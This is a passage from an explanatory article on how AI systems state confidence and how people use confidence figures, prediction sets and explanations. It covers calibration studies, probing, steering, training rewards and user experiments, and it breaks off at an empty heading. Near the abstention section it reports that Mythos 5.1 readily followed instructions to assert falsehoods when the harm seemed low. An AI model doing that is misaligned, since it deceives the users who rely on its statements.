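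The volunteer and the best models had nearly the same Brier score, but the volunteer's confidence figures gave a much better indication of which answers to believe. The Brier score rewards right answers as well as good confidence figures, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time, compared with 70.5% for the volunteer. If Gemini had reported 82.7% for every answer, it would have scored 0.827 × 0.173 = 0.143, so varying its figures improved its score by only 0.040. The volunteer would have scored 0.208 by reporting 70.5% every time, so varying the figures improved the volunteer's score by 0.103. (The volunteer's results for the four kinds of question average 66%, which would make the difference larger still.) This comparison includes only one volunteer, who cannot represent people in general.

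More reasoning helped up to a point. GPT-5 scored 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high (lower is better). Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question. On the unanswerable questions, the better models tended to report 25% confidence, even though they guessed right more often than that. Newer models have since replaced all 15 models tested.

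Michael and colleagues found the more familiar fault, overconfidence, in 11 mostly older models. They preregistered the study, which means they filed their analysis plan in advance. Across the question sets, the models' average stated confidence was 88%, while their accuracy was 79%. The models were overconfident on logic problems from the American law-school admission test, but underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, where most of them did well. The logic result is based on 86 of the original 230 questions, because the researchers kept only those that every model had answered in a usable form.

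Logic problems differ from trivia in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues devised a test, LifeEval, that varies difficulty and little else. The model receives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. It guesses the age at death and states its confidence that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers then calculate the true probability from US government life tables. For a guess k, a margin r and a person alive at age a, it is

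Pr(k − r ≤ age at death ≤ k + r) = Σ Sᵢ qᵢ

The sum runs over every age i from k − r to k + r. Sᵢ is the chance that someone alive at age a reaches age i, and qᵢ is the chance that someone who reaches age i dies at that age. The researchers can therefore compare each stated confidence with a known probability, whereas with an ordinary question they can only check whether the answer is right.

For guesses within one year, the hardest version, the models stated 34.2% confidence on average, but the true probability was 9.6%. For guesses within 20 years, they stated 80.5%, and the true probability was 92.0%. Psychologists call this pattern in people the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues say it arises because confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy and so responds too little to difficulty.

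The five reasoning models were much better calibrated than the six chat models. Their expected calibration error on LifeEval averaged 3.7 percentage points, compared with 15.0 for the chat models, and the correlation between their stated confidence and the true probability was 0.94, compared with 0.48. Michael and colleagues also measured how steeply overconfidence rose with difficulty. A slope of 1 means that a model's confidence stays the same however hard the question is. The slope was 0.996 for Claude Haiku 3, an older chat model, and averaged 0.168 for the reasoning models.

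No uniform correction can remove this error. Subtracting nine points from every confidence figure would make average confidence match average accuracy, but it would make the models even more underconfident on easy questions. A user who knows how overconfident a model is on average still has to judge whether a particular question is hard for that model.

### The gap between internal signals and stated numbers

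The table for Gemma suggests that a model's activations can hold information about its accuracy that its stated confidence leaves out. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) studied how this information relates to stated confidence in three open models with seven to eight billion parameters, small by current standards. They had each model answer the same questions 50 times and recorded how often it was right. They then fitted one probe to predict this success rate from the activations just before the model began to answer, and a second to predict the confidence the model stated when asked only for a rating. In Qwen2.5-7B, the model they report in most detail, the first probe accounted for up to 55% of the variation in success on new questions, and the second for up to 85% of the variation in stated confidence.

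Each probe is a list of weights, one for every activation, so it defines a direction in the space of possible activations. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. The cosine between the two probes stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Since two random directions in such a large space are almost always close to right angles, this means the signal for accuracy and the signal for stated confidence had almost nothing in common.

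A different way of finding the directions gave less simple results. Miao and Ungar subtracted the average activations for low values from the average for high values, once for accuracy and once for confidence. When the model only rated its confidence, the cosine between these directions reached +0.26. When it rated its confidence and solved the problem in the same response, the cosine fell as low as −0.63, which means the directions were partly opposed. Miao and Ungar attribute this to interference from the reasoning, although they told the model to give its rating before the solution. The reasoning models in LifeEval, which were larger and had more training in reasoning, were better calibrated, so the interference may not affect them.

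To change what a model states, Miao and Ungar used a technique called activation steering. They asked for ratings under 11 different instructions, ranging from cautious to confident, and took the average difference in activations between ratings above 75% and ratings below 25%. This difference, v, is the steering vector. While the model writes its rating, they add a multiple of v to its activations h:

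new activations = h + αv

On mathematics problems, the stated confidence of one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 45.3% without steering, 18.2% when steered with α = −0.75, and 85.8% when steered with α = +0.75.

The full procedure chooses α separately for each question. The accuracy probe first estimates the model's chance of being right, say 40%. A table compiled from earlier questions gives the α that usually produces a statement of 40%. The model then states its confidence 50 times with that much steering, and the final figure is the average. Calibration error fell from 14.9 points to 3.7 in Llama, from 35.1 to 3.3 in Mistral-7B and from 36.0 to 10.7 in Qwen2.5-7B. Token probabilities on the same problems were off by 68 points or more.

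However, anyone with access to the activations could display the probe's accurate estimate directly, without steering the model. Steering is useful mainly when the figure has to appear in the model's own text. Miao and Ungar leave open whether their findings hold for larger models or for questions without a checkable answer.

### Training models to report confidence

Training changes a model's statements of confidence, so it helps users who have no access to the model's activations. But some training can make those statements less accurate. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and Michael and colleagues suggest that if people prefer answers that sound sure, models will learn to report more confidence.

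The remedy is to reward accurate confidence. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and the training process makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, compare five methods of this kind. One of them uses the reward

R = z − (c − z)²

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. A wrong answer with 100% confidence earns −1, and a wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0. The subtracted term is the Brier score for a single answer, so the model earns most by stating its true chance of being right, p. Its expected reward is then p², so it also earns more by choosing answers that are more likely to be right.

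In practice the model can learn only from figures it already produces. Wang and colleagues found that in three open models fewer than 5% of responses had a confidence below 50%, and that high figures dominated even among wrong answers. They prove that training pushes the frequency of a figure up or down in proportion to how often the model already uses it. If "30%" appears once in 1,000 responses, training barely strengthens it, however accurate it would be. After training with this reward, one model was right 39.1% less often on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

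Wang and colleagues therefore add a preparatory stage. The model answers each training question 50 times, and each response gets a target halfway between the question's success rate and its own result. If the model is right in 20 of the 50 attempts, or 40%, the right responses get a target of 70% and the wrong ones 20%, which still averages 40%. The researchers then select equal numbers of responses for every target value and train the model to state those figures. It imitates the reasoning only of the right responses. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, with calibration error in percentage points:

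| Training | Mathematics: error | Mathematics: AUROC | Other questions: error | Other questions: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of these | 34.4 | 0.72 | 46.9 | 0.66 |
| Reward for right answers only | 31.5 | 0.73 | 51.5 | 0.64 |
| Reward for right answers and calibration | 14.5 | 0.82 | 31.2 | 0.69 |
| The same after the preparatory stage | 8.6 | 0.86 | 18.2 | 0.71 |

By these averages, the calibration reward alone improved discrimination, most clearly in mathematics, although Wang and colleagues write that it failed to do so during training. All the training questions were mathematical, and on other subjects even the best version was off by 18 points. A hospital could not assume that a model trained to be calibrated on one kind of question would be calibrated on the hospital's questions.

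Cacioli tried to train Gemma 3 4B to state, as its confidence, the share of its ten sampled answers that were correct, but the attempt failed its preregistered test. To avoid teaching the model wrong answers, Cacioli kept only the questions on which its most common answer was right. Nearly all the remaining targets were 95%, so the model had no examples of when to report low confidence. AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and accuracy on trivia fell from 57.2% to 49.6%.

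In an unplanned follow-up, Cacioli trained on all 2,000 questions, and AUROC rose to 0.774. But the model now almost always gave one of two confidence figures, 5% or 95%. Answers marked 95% were right 77.1% of the time, and those marked 5% were right 22.3% of the time. An engineer could fix that by relabelling the figures. The model also still answered only 49.7% of the questions correctly, and that loss of accuracy is harder to fix. On a different test, the AUROC was 0.616.

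### Declining to answer

A model can also abstain when it is unsure. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs c points and an abstention earns nothing. By the same reasoning as for the biopsy, the model should answer only if its chance p of being right satisfies

p > c ÷ (1 + c)

If wrong answers carry no penalty, as in a test that counts only right ones, the model should always guess. If the penalty equals the reward for a right answer, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. If the penalty is nine times the reward, that threshold rises to 90%. An abstention in effect tells the doctor that the model's confidence fell below a threshold, but the developer sets that threshold through training, and it may not suit her. If the model states an accurate probability instead, she can apply her own threshold.

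A refusal does not always indicate doubt, either. In the test by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, most refusals were responses to the questions about words in books, and the usual reason was copyright. They also cite AbstentionBench, a 2025 benchmark in which further training in reasoning could make models worse at abstaining from unanswerable questions.

Developers now report on abstention in system cards, which describe their tests of new models. In the card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that the model abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, on factual questions without access to sources. It gave more right answers but also more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. If that score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, the extra answers were wrong at least as often as right. Mythos 5.1 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to follow an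 instruction to assert something false when the harm seemed low, so the company that deploys a model can influence how reliable its statements are.

The next version, Mythos 5.2, is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2 with looser restrictions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes its system card on an exercise in which expert teams used the model for demanding biological research tasks. Most participants said that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed. But according to the card, the model was "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty", because it rated small variations on existing work as more novel than they were. Judgments of novelty have no answer key, so no one can check them by counting right and wrong answers.

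In *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark (极客公园) reports that developers who tried OpenAI's GPT-6.2 in November found that it hallucinated more, despite its high benchmark scores. A model hallucinates when it presents false statements as fact. These first impressions are weak evidence, and a hallucination rate can also rise simply because a model answers more questions instead of abstaining, as the results for Mythos 5.1 show.

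### Forecasting contests

AI systems do much better in contests that score probabilities over many questions. On the website Metaculus, people and AI systems, called bots, forecast future events and receive scores once the outcomes are known. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie. The gap was about as small in the spring, but a year before that it was 20 points.

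The task may be part of the explanation. A forecaster estimates the probability of an event in the world, whereas a model that rates its own answer estimates the chance that it made a mistake. LifeEval resembles forecasting in this respect, and the reasoning models were close to calibrated on it.

Repeated scoring may also help, because a builder who sees that events given a 90% chance happened only 75% of the time can correct the bot's later forecasts, and can drop a model or prompt that scores badly. A proper scoring rule penalizes exaggerated confidence, while training on human ratings may reward it. There is also a selection effect, since the ten best bots are by definition those whose probabilities were most accurate. The comparison does not separate these effects from improvements in the underlying models.

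When a doctor asks a general-purpose model a single question, none of this has been done to the number it gives. A hospital that asks a model the same kind of question hundreds of times could use its own records to correct the stated figures, but it would have to start again whenever the developer replaced the model. In 2026, this has sometimes happened within a few months.

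## What do people do with the confidence they are shown?

Even an accurate and informative confidence figure helps a doctor only if she responds to it in the right cases. In experiments, people usually follow an AI system's advice more often when the system reports high confidence. This helps when the confident answers are right, but it makes a confident error more harmful than an error shown without a confidence figure.

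### Confident advice, right and wrong

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) asked 184 people to solve 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants first answered alone, then saw a suggestion with high, medium or low confidence and could change their answer. The scripted suggestions were correct on 10 of the puzzles. In a pilot study, people working alone solved about 26%.

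On 8 puzzles the confidence matched whether the suggestion was right, meaning it was high for a right answer or low for a wrong one. On 7 it was mismatched, and on the other 5 it was medium. Participants' accuracy rose between their first and final answers by 20 percentage points on the matched puzzles and by 2 points on the mismatched ones.

Fregosi and colleagues use "calibrated" for the matched cases, where confidence is high on a right answer or low on a wrong one. Confidence that always matched in this way would be closer to perfect discrimination, which real systems do not have. A calibrated system is still wrong on one in five of the answers it marks 80%, and the study would classify each of those errors as miscalibrated. A real system produces both matched and mismatched cases, and across these 15 puzzles the average gain was about 12 points.

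Participants followed the confidence labels even though the labels pointed the right way only slightly more often than the wrong way. When a participant's first answer was wrong and the suggestion was right, the odds of staying wrong were about half the odds of switching to the right answer if the suggestion carried high confidence, but about six times those odds if it carried low confidence. Wrong suggestions had a weaker effect on participants who started with the right answer, most of whom kept it even when the suggestion carried high confidence.

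All participants solved the puzzles in the same order, and the matched and mismatched cases used different puzzles. Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge that some of the difference between 20 points and 2 may therefore come from the puzzles themselves or from what participants had already seen.

Participants also rated each suggestion's usefulness from 1 to 4. High-confidence suggestions averaged 2.48 and low-confidence ones 1.87, but the matched cases scored only slightly higher than the mismatched ones, at 2.21 and 2.09. A hospital that chose a display by asking doctors which they found most useful might pick the one that showed the highest confidence.

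### Overconfident and underconfident systems

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, varied an AI's confidence while keeping its accuracy the same. In their first experiment, 126 people judged whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. People working alone were right 65.1% of the time, and the AI was right 70% of the time. The AI's confidence averaged 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for a third, with individual figures within 15 points of the average. The 70% group's AI was well calibrated only in the sense that its average confidence equalled its accuracy.

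A second experiment, with another 126 people, added a warning and feedback. Before ten practice photographs, participants were told whether their AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. They then saw whether each practice answer was right and, at the end, how accurate the AI had been. In both experiments the main task had 30 photographs and no feedback.

| Average confidence shown | Advice adopted, no warning | Accuracy gain, no warning | Advice adopted, with warning and feedback | Accuracy gain, with warning and feedback |
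|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 40.5% | 6.5 points | 44.9% | 7.0 points |
| 70% (well calibrated) | 57.0% | 11.9 points | 58.8% | 12.5 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | 69.6% | 7.2 points | 46.1% | 8.0 points |

Without the warning, a ten-point shift in the AI's average confidence changed adoption of its advice by 13 to 16 points and removed about 40% of the benefit of having the AI. Participants accepted more wrong advice from the overconfident AI and rejected more correct advice from the underconfident one. Only about 27% of participants with a miscalibrated AI noticed. Most thought its confidence was about right, and during practice they could compare it only with their own guesses.

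With the warning and feedback, about three-quarters recognised the problem. People with the overconfident AI now took its advice less often than people with the well-calibrated one. They accepted less wrong advice but also rejected more correct advice, so their decisions did not become significantly more accurate. They also reported less trust in the AI's answers, although these were as accurate as the answers other participants received.

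The experiment cannot separate the effect of the warning from that of the feedback. The warning may also have led people to discount the figures too much, because it described an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one.

Exaggerated confidence can help when people give good advice too little weight. Fregosi and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou in which people's accuracy sometimes improved when an AI appeared more confident than it was. But a doctor who compares an AI's displayed confidence with a threshold for ordering a biopsy needs the true probability. Li and colleagues warn that anyone able to adjust displayed confidence could use it to steer people against their own interests.

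### When the AI is worse than the person

The value of displayed confidence may also depend on how accurate the AI is. Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023), in *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, asked 135 people to sort distorted photographs into 16 categories. Each person had help from one of three classifiers, one less accurate than people, one about as accurate, and one more accurate. Some participants saw only the classifier's top choice. Others saw all 16 categories shaded in green, with darker shades for higher confidence.

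Showing confidence raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14% with the best classifier, lowered them by 23% with the worst, and had no significant effect with the middle one. Someone who would otherwise be right 70% of the time would be right about 73% of the time when shown the best classifier's confidence, and about 64% of the time when shown the worst's. People still did better with the worst classifier's help than alone, but they gained less when they could see its confidence.

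The display also changed how often people switched their answers, raising the odds by 56% with the worst classifier and lowering them by 30% with the best. People followed the best classifier less often but were right more often, which is evidence that they were selective about when to follow it.

However, the least accurate classifier was also the worst calibrated. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suggest that its misleading confidence may have caused the harm, but their experiment cannot separate the effect of misleading confidence from that of low accuracy. The shaded display also showed people alternative answers, so its effects may not come from confidence alone.

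Other studies find modest benefits. In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023), seeing an AI's predictions raised people's accuracy substantially. Adding uncertainty information raised it a little further, though this second gain was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). Participants' confidence also matched their accuracy best when they saw the uncertainty information.

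Even with such information, people may follow errors they could have caught. In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, Cao, Liu and Huang (2024) studied ways of presenting an AI's uncertainty about medical images to people who were right 53% of the time on their own. After they saw the AI's output, their accuracy rose on every image the AI had classified correctly and fell on all three it had misclassified, even though more than half of the participants could classify two of those three correctly.

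### Numbers and words

Fregosi and colleagues expressed a system's confidence in words rather than numbers because many people find probabilities hard to interpret. People also disagree about what a number means. For example, 75% counted as high confidence in one earlier study and medium in another.

If a system reports confidence in words, its designer has to settle that disagreement by deciding where "high" begins. Labels can also hide differences that would change a decision. "Benign, high confidence" could mean a 15% chance of cancer or a 1% chance. A doctor whose threshold for a biopsy is 10% should order one in the first case but not in the second. A label may be enough for someone who only has to choose the most likely answer to a puzzle, but the doctor needs a number to compare with her threshold.

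People may turn numerical confidence into rough categories. According to Fregosi and colleagues, participants in a 2020 study by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy trusted advice more when confidence was above 80% and were sceptical when it was below 60%. The experiments by Fregosi and colleagues and by Li and colleagues do not show whether words or numbers work better, because one used only words, the other used only numbers, and the tasks were different.

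### How conformal prediction builds a set

A system can also express doubt by listing several possible answers. Conformal prediction, which Vovk and colleagues set out in 2005, produces such a list, called a prediction set, that contains the true answer with a chosen probability. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, use the example of a doctor who assesses skin conditions from photographs that patients send in.

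Suppose her clinic wants the true diagnosis to be in the set at least 80% of the time. It takes nine photographs with known diagnoses that played no part in training the system. For each one it calculates

score = 1 − the probability the system gave to the true diagnosis

A high score means that the system gave the correct diagnosis a low probability. From smallest to largest, the nine scores are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90. The clinic adds one to the number of photographs and multiplies the result by the chosen coverage, which gives 10 × 0.8 = 8. It therefore uses the eighth-smallest score, 0.70, as its cut-off. The set for a new photograph includes every diagnosis with a score of 0.70 or less, meaning a probability of at least 30%.

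For one new patient, the system gives eczema 45%, psoriasis 35%, melanoma 15% and ringworm 5%, and the set is {eczema, psoriasis}. For another, it gives eczema 85%, and the set is {eczema}. A larger set indicates more doubt.

The method works because of a simple fact about ranks. If the new photograph comes from the same population as the other nine, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten are ranked. In eight of those places it is no higher than the cut-off, so the set contains the true diagnosis. In general,

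Pr(true answer is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

where α is the error rate the clinic accepts, here 20%. The guarantee does not require the system's probabilities to be calibrated, although poor probabilities tend to produce larger sets. A real clinic would use many more than nine photographs, because with so few the coverage it actually gets could be well above or below 80%.

The coverage guarantee is an average over all patients. Suppose 2% of patients have melanoma and the prediction set never includes it, while the set includes the true diagnosis for 92% of everyone else. Overall coverage is 0.98 × 0.92, or about 90%, so a clinic that asked for 90% would see nothing wrong. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (Ding, Fermanian and Salmon, 2025) studies this problem in plant identification, where a few species have thousands of photographs and many have only a handful. The rare species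 are often the threatened ones that botanists most want to find.

One remedy is to calculate a separate cut-off for each diagnosis, which guarantees the chosen coverage for each. But for 90% coverage, a diagnosis with fewer than nine known cases has no valid cut-off and must go into every set. When the task is to identify species and thousands of them are rare, the sets become too long to use.

Ding and colleagues propose two compromises. The first divides each probability by how common the answer is, so a 15% chance of a condition that 2% of patients have ranks above a 45% chance of one that half of them have. The second sets the cut-off for each answer between the general cut-off and the one specific to that answer. The second method weakens the guarantee from 1 − α to 1 − 2α, though coverage stayed close to 1 − α in their tests.

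### What people do with prediction sets

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered trial in which 450 people each did one of three tasks: recognising objects shown for 0.22 seconds, naming the emotion in an online comment, or saying what kind of thing a name in a sentence referred to. On each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the model's three most likely answers, and 50 saw a conformal set. The two kinds of list contained the true answer about equally often, but the conformal sets were shorter, averaging 1.7 to 2.5 answers.

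People shown conformal sets were significantly more accurate on all three tasks than people who had no help and people who always saw three answers. On the emotion task, they were right 59.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those who always saw three answers. The benefit was greatest when the set contained a single answer. Such a set is much like an ordinary high-confidence recommendation, so some of the gain may come from the confidence that its size conveys.

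Conformal sets helped people much less when Cresswell and colleagues replaced the object-recognition model, which was right 83.3% of the time, with one that was right 61.1% of the time. On two of the three tasks, the original model's top answer was right more often than people who had its help. No group in the trial saw a percentage, so the trial does not show whether a set is more useful than an ordinary confidence figure.

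A designer can also require people to choose an answer from the prediction set. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested this with 2,751 people who made 194,407 judgments about images. People who had to choose from the set were more accurate than those who could choose an answer outside it. That freedom helps only if people recognise when the true answer is missing from the set, and participants apparently did this too poorly to benefit.

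Under the strict rule, a smaller set makes the choice easier but omits the true answer more often, in which case the person is certain to be wrong. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez therefore look for the error rate α at which people do best by testing different values on real users. To speed up the search, they assume that a person who picks the right answer from a long list would also pick it from a shorter list that still contained it. One person's success then provides information about many values of α.

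Requiring people to choose from a prediction set can cause harm when they would have been right on their own. Suppose the set omits the true diagnosis for 50 of 1,000 patients, and a doctor working alone would have diagnosed 30 of those 50 correctly. The rule then causes 30 errors, even if it prevents 80 others and raises overall accuracy. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, give a method for keeping the frequency of such harm below a chosen level. Using data from two studies of people, they find a trade-off between this harm and accuracy. A strict rule may suit a company that labels thousands of images, but a doctor who can see that the right diagnosis is missing has good reason to object.

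Hullman and colleagues question whether a prediction set gives a decision-maker the information she needs, partly because its stated coverage describes the procedure over many patients. With 80% coverage, the chance that a particular patient's set contains the truth may be higher or lower than 80%. They point out that some applied papers wrongly describe conformal prediction as giving "personalized" or "individualized" uncertainty.

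A set also does not show which of its members is more likely. Hullman and colleagues imagine three conditions, A, B and C, with chances of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 before anyone sees the set. The system then reports {B, C} with 95% coverage. A doctor who still considers B twice as likely as C will put B at about 63%, C at 32% and A at 5%. Another may treat B and C as equally likely and ignore A. A third may prepare for whichever condition in the set would be worse to miss. The three doctors could choose different treatments, and the set does not determine which is right. The third approach is best for a doctor who knows only the set and wants to limit the worst outcome, but not necessarily for one who wants the best average result.

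In the skin example, the set {eczema, psoriasis} leaves out a 15% chance of melanoma. If the system's probabilities were calibrated, that figure alone could justify sending the patient to a specialist. A set is more useful when there are too many possible answers for a person to consider. According to Hullman and colleagues, some people use a set to check an answer they have already reached, and others use it as a list of possibilities to examine. But a doctor may have information the system lacks, such as how long the patient has had the rash, and neither the set nor its coverage takes that into account.

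### The system's record on similar cases

A system could report how often it has been right on similar cases instead of giving a confidence figure. The doctor whose AI system does badly on dense breast tissue would then see "right on 70% of scans like this one" next to its recommendation, instead of having to rely on the system's overall accuracy of 90%.

*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compared this kind of record with other displays. Its 272 participants judged whether each of 40 Californians earned more than $80,000, based on facts such as age, education and working hours. The AI was right on 32 of the 40, or 80%. Participants learned the correct answer after each judgment.

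Behzad and colleagues produced the record by training a second model, a decision tree, to predict where the first one made mistakes. The tree sorted people into groups through a series of simple questions, and participants saw how often the AI had been right for people in the same group. The tree predicted mistakes fairly poorly. On a sample with equal numbers of right and wrong predictions, it classified only 66% correctly.

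The AI was wrong in 8 of the 40 cases. In 4 of those 8, the displayed confidence and the record were both below 80%, which gave some warning. In the other 4, both were misleadingly high. The right-hand columns of the table compare the odds of following the AI with the odds for people who saw only its recommendation.

| What participants saw | Accuracy | AI right | AI wrong, figure low | AI wrong, figure high |
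|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | – | – | – |
| Recommendation only | 79.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Recommendation and overall accuracy | 79.6% | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Recommendation and confidence | 82.5% | 2.1 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Recommendation and record on similar cases | 81.5% | 2.2 | 0.6 | 1.9 |

Telling people that the AI was 80% accurate made them follow it somewhat more but did not make them better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The increase was about the same for both, although the increase on wrong answers could be due to chance. Showing confidence and showing the record each made people more selective. They followed the AI more when it was right and less when it was wrong and the figure shown was low, but they also followed it more when it was wrong and the figure was high.

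In *Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), a paper on medical AI, Gurney, Behzad and colleagues use a study of 272 participants to argue that doctors should see the system's record on similar cases. According to their summary, showing this record improved decisions, while stating overall accuracy did not, and the record was "especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident".

The 2025 results give weaker support for this. The groups shown confidence or the record both did significantly better than people without AI, while the group shown overall accuracy did not. But the record group scored one point lower than the confidence group and only about two points higher than the overall-accuracy group. Each group's difference from people without AI has a standard error of 1.7 points, so these smaller gaps could easily be due to chance. When the AI was wrong and the figure shown was high, the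 record misled people less than confidence did, but that difference was not significant either. People who saw the record still followed those errors more often than people who saw only the recommendation. The participants were members of the public judging incomes, so doctors judging patients may respond differently.

A related approach is to describe in words where a system tends to fail. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), people who could tell two kinds of woodpecker apart on their own did significantly worse when they saw the AI's prediction. People who were also told about the AI's mistakes on these birds did better than those who saw only the prediction. On another task, the descriptions improved overall accuracy mainly because people relied more on the AI in cases the descriptions did not cover.

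Both approaches depend on choosing the right groups, and a narrow group may contain too few cases for a reliable estimate. A system that was right on 8 of 10 similar scans could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 50% to 95%. A hospital could show the number of cases with the percentage, or combine a small group's record with the overall record so that a few errors do not change the figure too much.

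### Long answers and confident wording

When a language model answers in free text, its wording and the length of its answer also affect how sure it seems. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues showed people models' answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions, each with an explanation, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. They compared these judgments with the models' internal confidence, taken from the probabilities the models computed.

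People who read the models' usual explanations overestimated how accurate the answers were. They were also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones than the models' internal confidence was. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. A doctor who asks about a drug might therefore believe three paragraphs more readily than one sentence with the same conclusion.

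Steyvers and colleagues then changed the explanations so that their wording reflected the model's internal confidence, with expressions of doubt where it was low. People became better at estimating the model's accuracy and at telling right answers from wrong ones. This suggests that readers take account of doubt in a text when it is a reliable sign of error. But the method needs a good internal measure of confidence, which users of closed models often cannot get. If a model expresses doubt regardless of its internal confidence, readers could reject right answers.

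## Do explanations help people tell right outputs from wrong ones?

Many systems give reasons for their outputs, such as a highlighted part of a scan from a radiology system or a paragraph from a language model. These explanations can help a doctor tell right outputs from wrong ones if they give her evidence she lacked, such as a measurement from an earlier scan she had not opened, or if they make the answer easier to check by directing her to the few details that matter. But an explanation may only persuade her, as the longer answers did in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues. She then accepts more right outputs and more wrong ones, without getting better at telling them apart.

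### What an ideal reasoner gains

Suppose the doctor has the scan, x, and the system's output, ŷ, and the system computes its highlighting, z, from those two things alone. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo and colleagues prove that for an ideal decision-maker

best expected result with x, ŷ and z = best expected result with x and ŷ

The highlighting z has zero value of information for her. It can't hurt her, because she can ignore it, and she could work it out herself from x and ŷ, so any policy that uses z has an equivalent that uses only x and ŷ. By the same argument, the recommendation itself has zero value of information for an ideal reasoner who has everything the system used to compute it.

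Recommendations can help real doctors because doctors cannot extract all the information in a scan, and explanations can help them for the same reason. Suppose a system reports that 8,051 is not a prime number and explains that it equals 83 × 97. An ideal reasoner would know the factors immediately. Most people would need several minutes to find them but could check the multiplication in seconds. If the system instead described a thorough search for factors without naming any, the explanation might sound just as convincing, but people could not check it by multiplying.

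The theorem does not cover explanations that draw on material the person lacks, such as a document the system has retrieved. Such explanations can help even an ideal reasoner.

In their chest X-ray demonstration, Guo and colleagues also measured how much an ideal reasoner could learn from the explanation alone. Showing a similar past case was more informative than marking the features that most influenced the prediction. But every kind of explanation was far less informative than the patient's full data, so a doctor who read the explanation instead of examining the scan would lose most of the available information.

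### From persuasion to the cost of checking

Early experiments often found that explanations improved people's decisions. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that the AI in those experiments was usually much more accurate than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people working alone were right 51.1% of the time, the AI 87.0%, and people with the AI's help and explanations 74.6%. Anything that made people follow such an AI more often would have raised their accuracy, whether or not they understood its reasons.

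Bansal and colleagues chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They had 1,626 people either judge whether beer and book reviews were positive or answer logic questions from the American law-school admission test (LSAT). Some participants saw the AI's recommendation and confidence. Others also saw an explanation, with highlighted words for the reviews and a short written argument for the logic questions. Explanations made people more likely to accept the recommendation whether it was right or wrong, so their accuracy rose when the AI was right and fell when it was wrong, with little net change.

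Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, proposed a reason. People weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, and in most earlier experiments checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. Someone who has to read a whole passage to check an argument about it could simply answer the question herself. Their account is verbal, but an inequality captures the main idea. Checking is worthwhile if

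chance the AI is wrong × chance the check catches the error × cost of an uncaught error > cost of checking

Suppose a system is wrong in one case in ten, a check catches every error, and an uncaught error adds half an hour of work. Checking then saves an average of three minutes per case. If a check takes five minutes without an explanation and one minute with one, the explanation makes checking worthwhile. But if the system is wrong in only one case in 100, checking saves an average of 18 seconds, and even the one-minute check takes longer than that.

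Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five studies, with 731 people in total, in which a simulated AI helped participants find the exit of a maze. On easy mazes, people followed wrong advice as often with an explanation as without one. On harder mazes, they followed it less often when it came with an explanation, and easier explanations had a larger effect. People also followed wrong advice less often when a correct answer paid more.

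This theory fits mazes, because following a proposed route takes less effort than finding one. Many professional judgments are no easier to check than to make. For example, a doctor can see which part of a scan the system highlighted, but deciding whether that part looks malignant may be as hard as reading the scan without help.

Designers can also force people to think, for example by making them wait before they see an explanation. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, a 2021 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that such measures made people rely less on wrong advice but also less on right advice.

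### Picture puzzles

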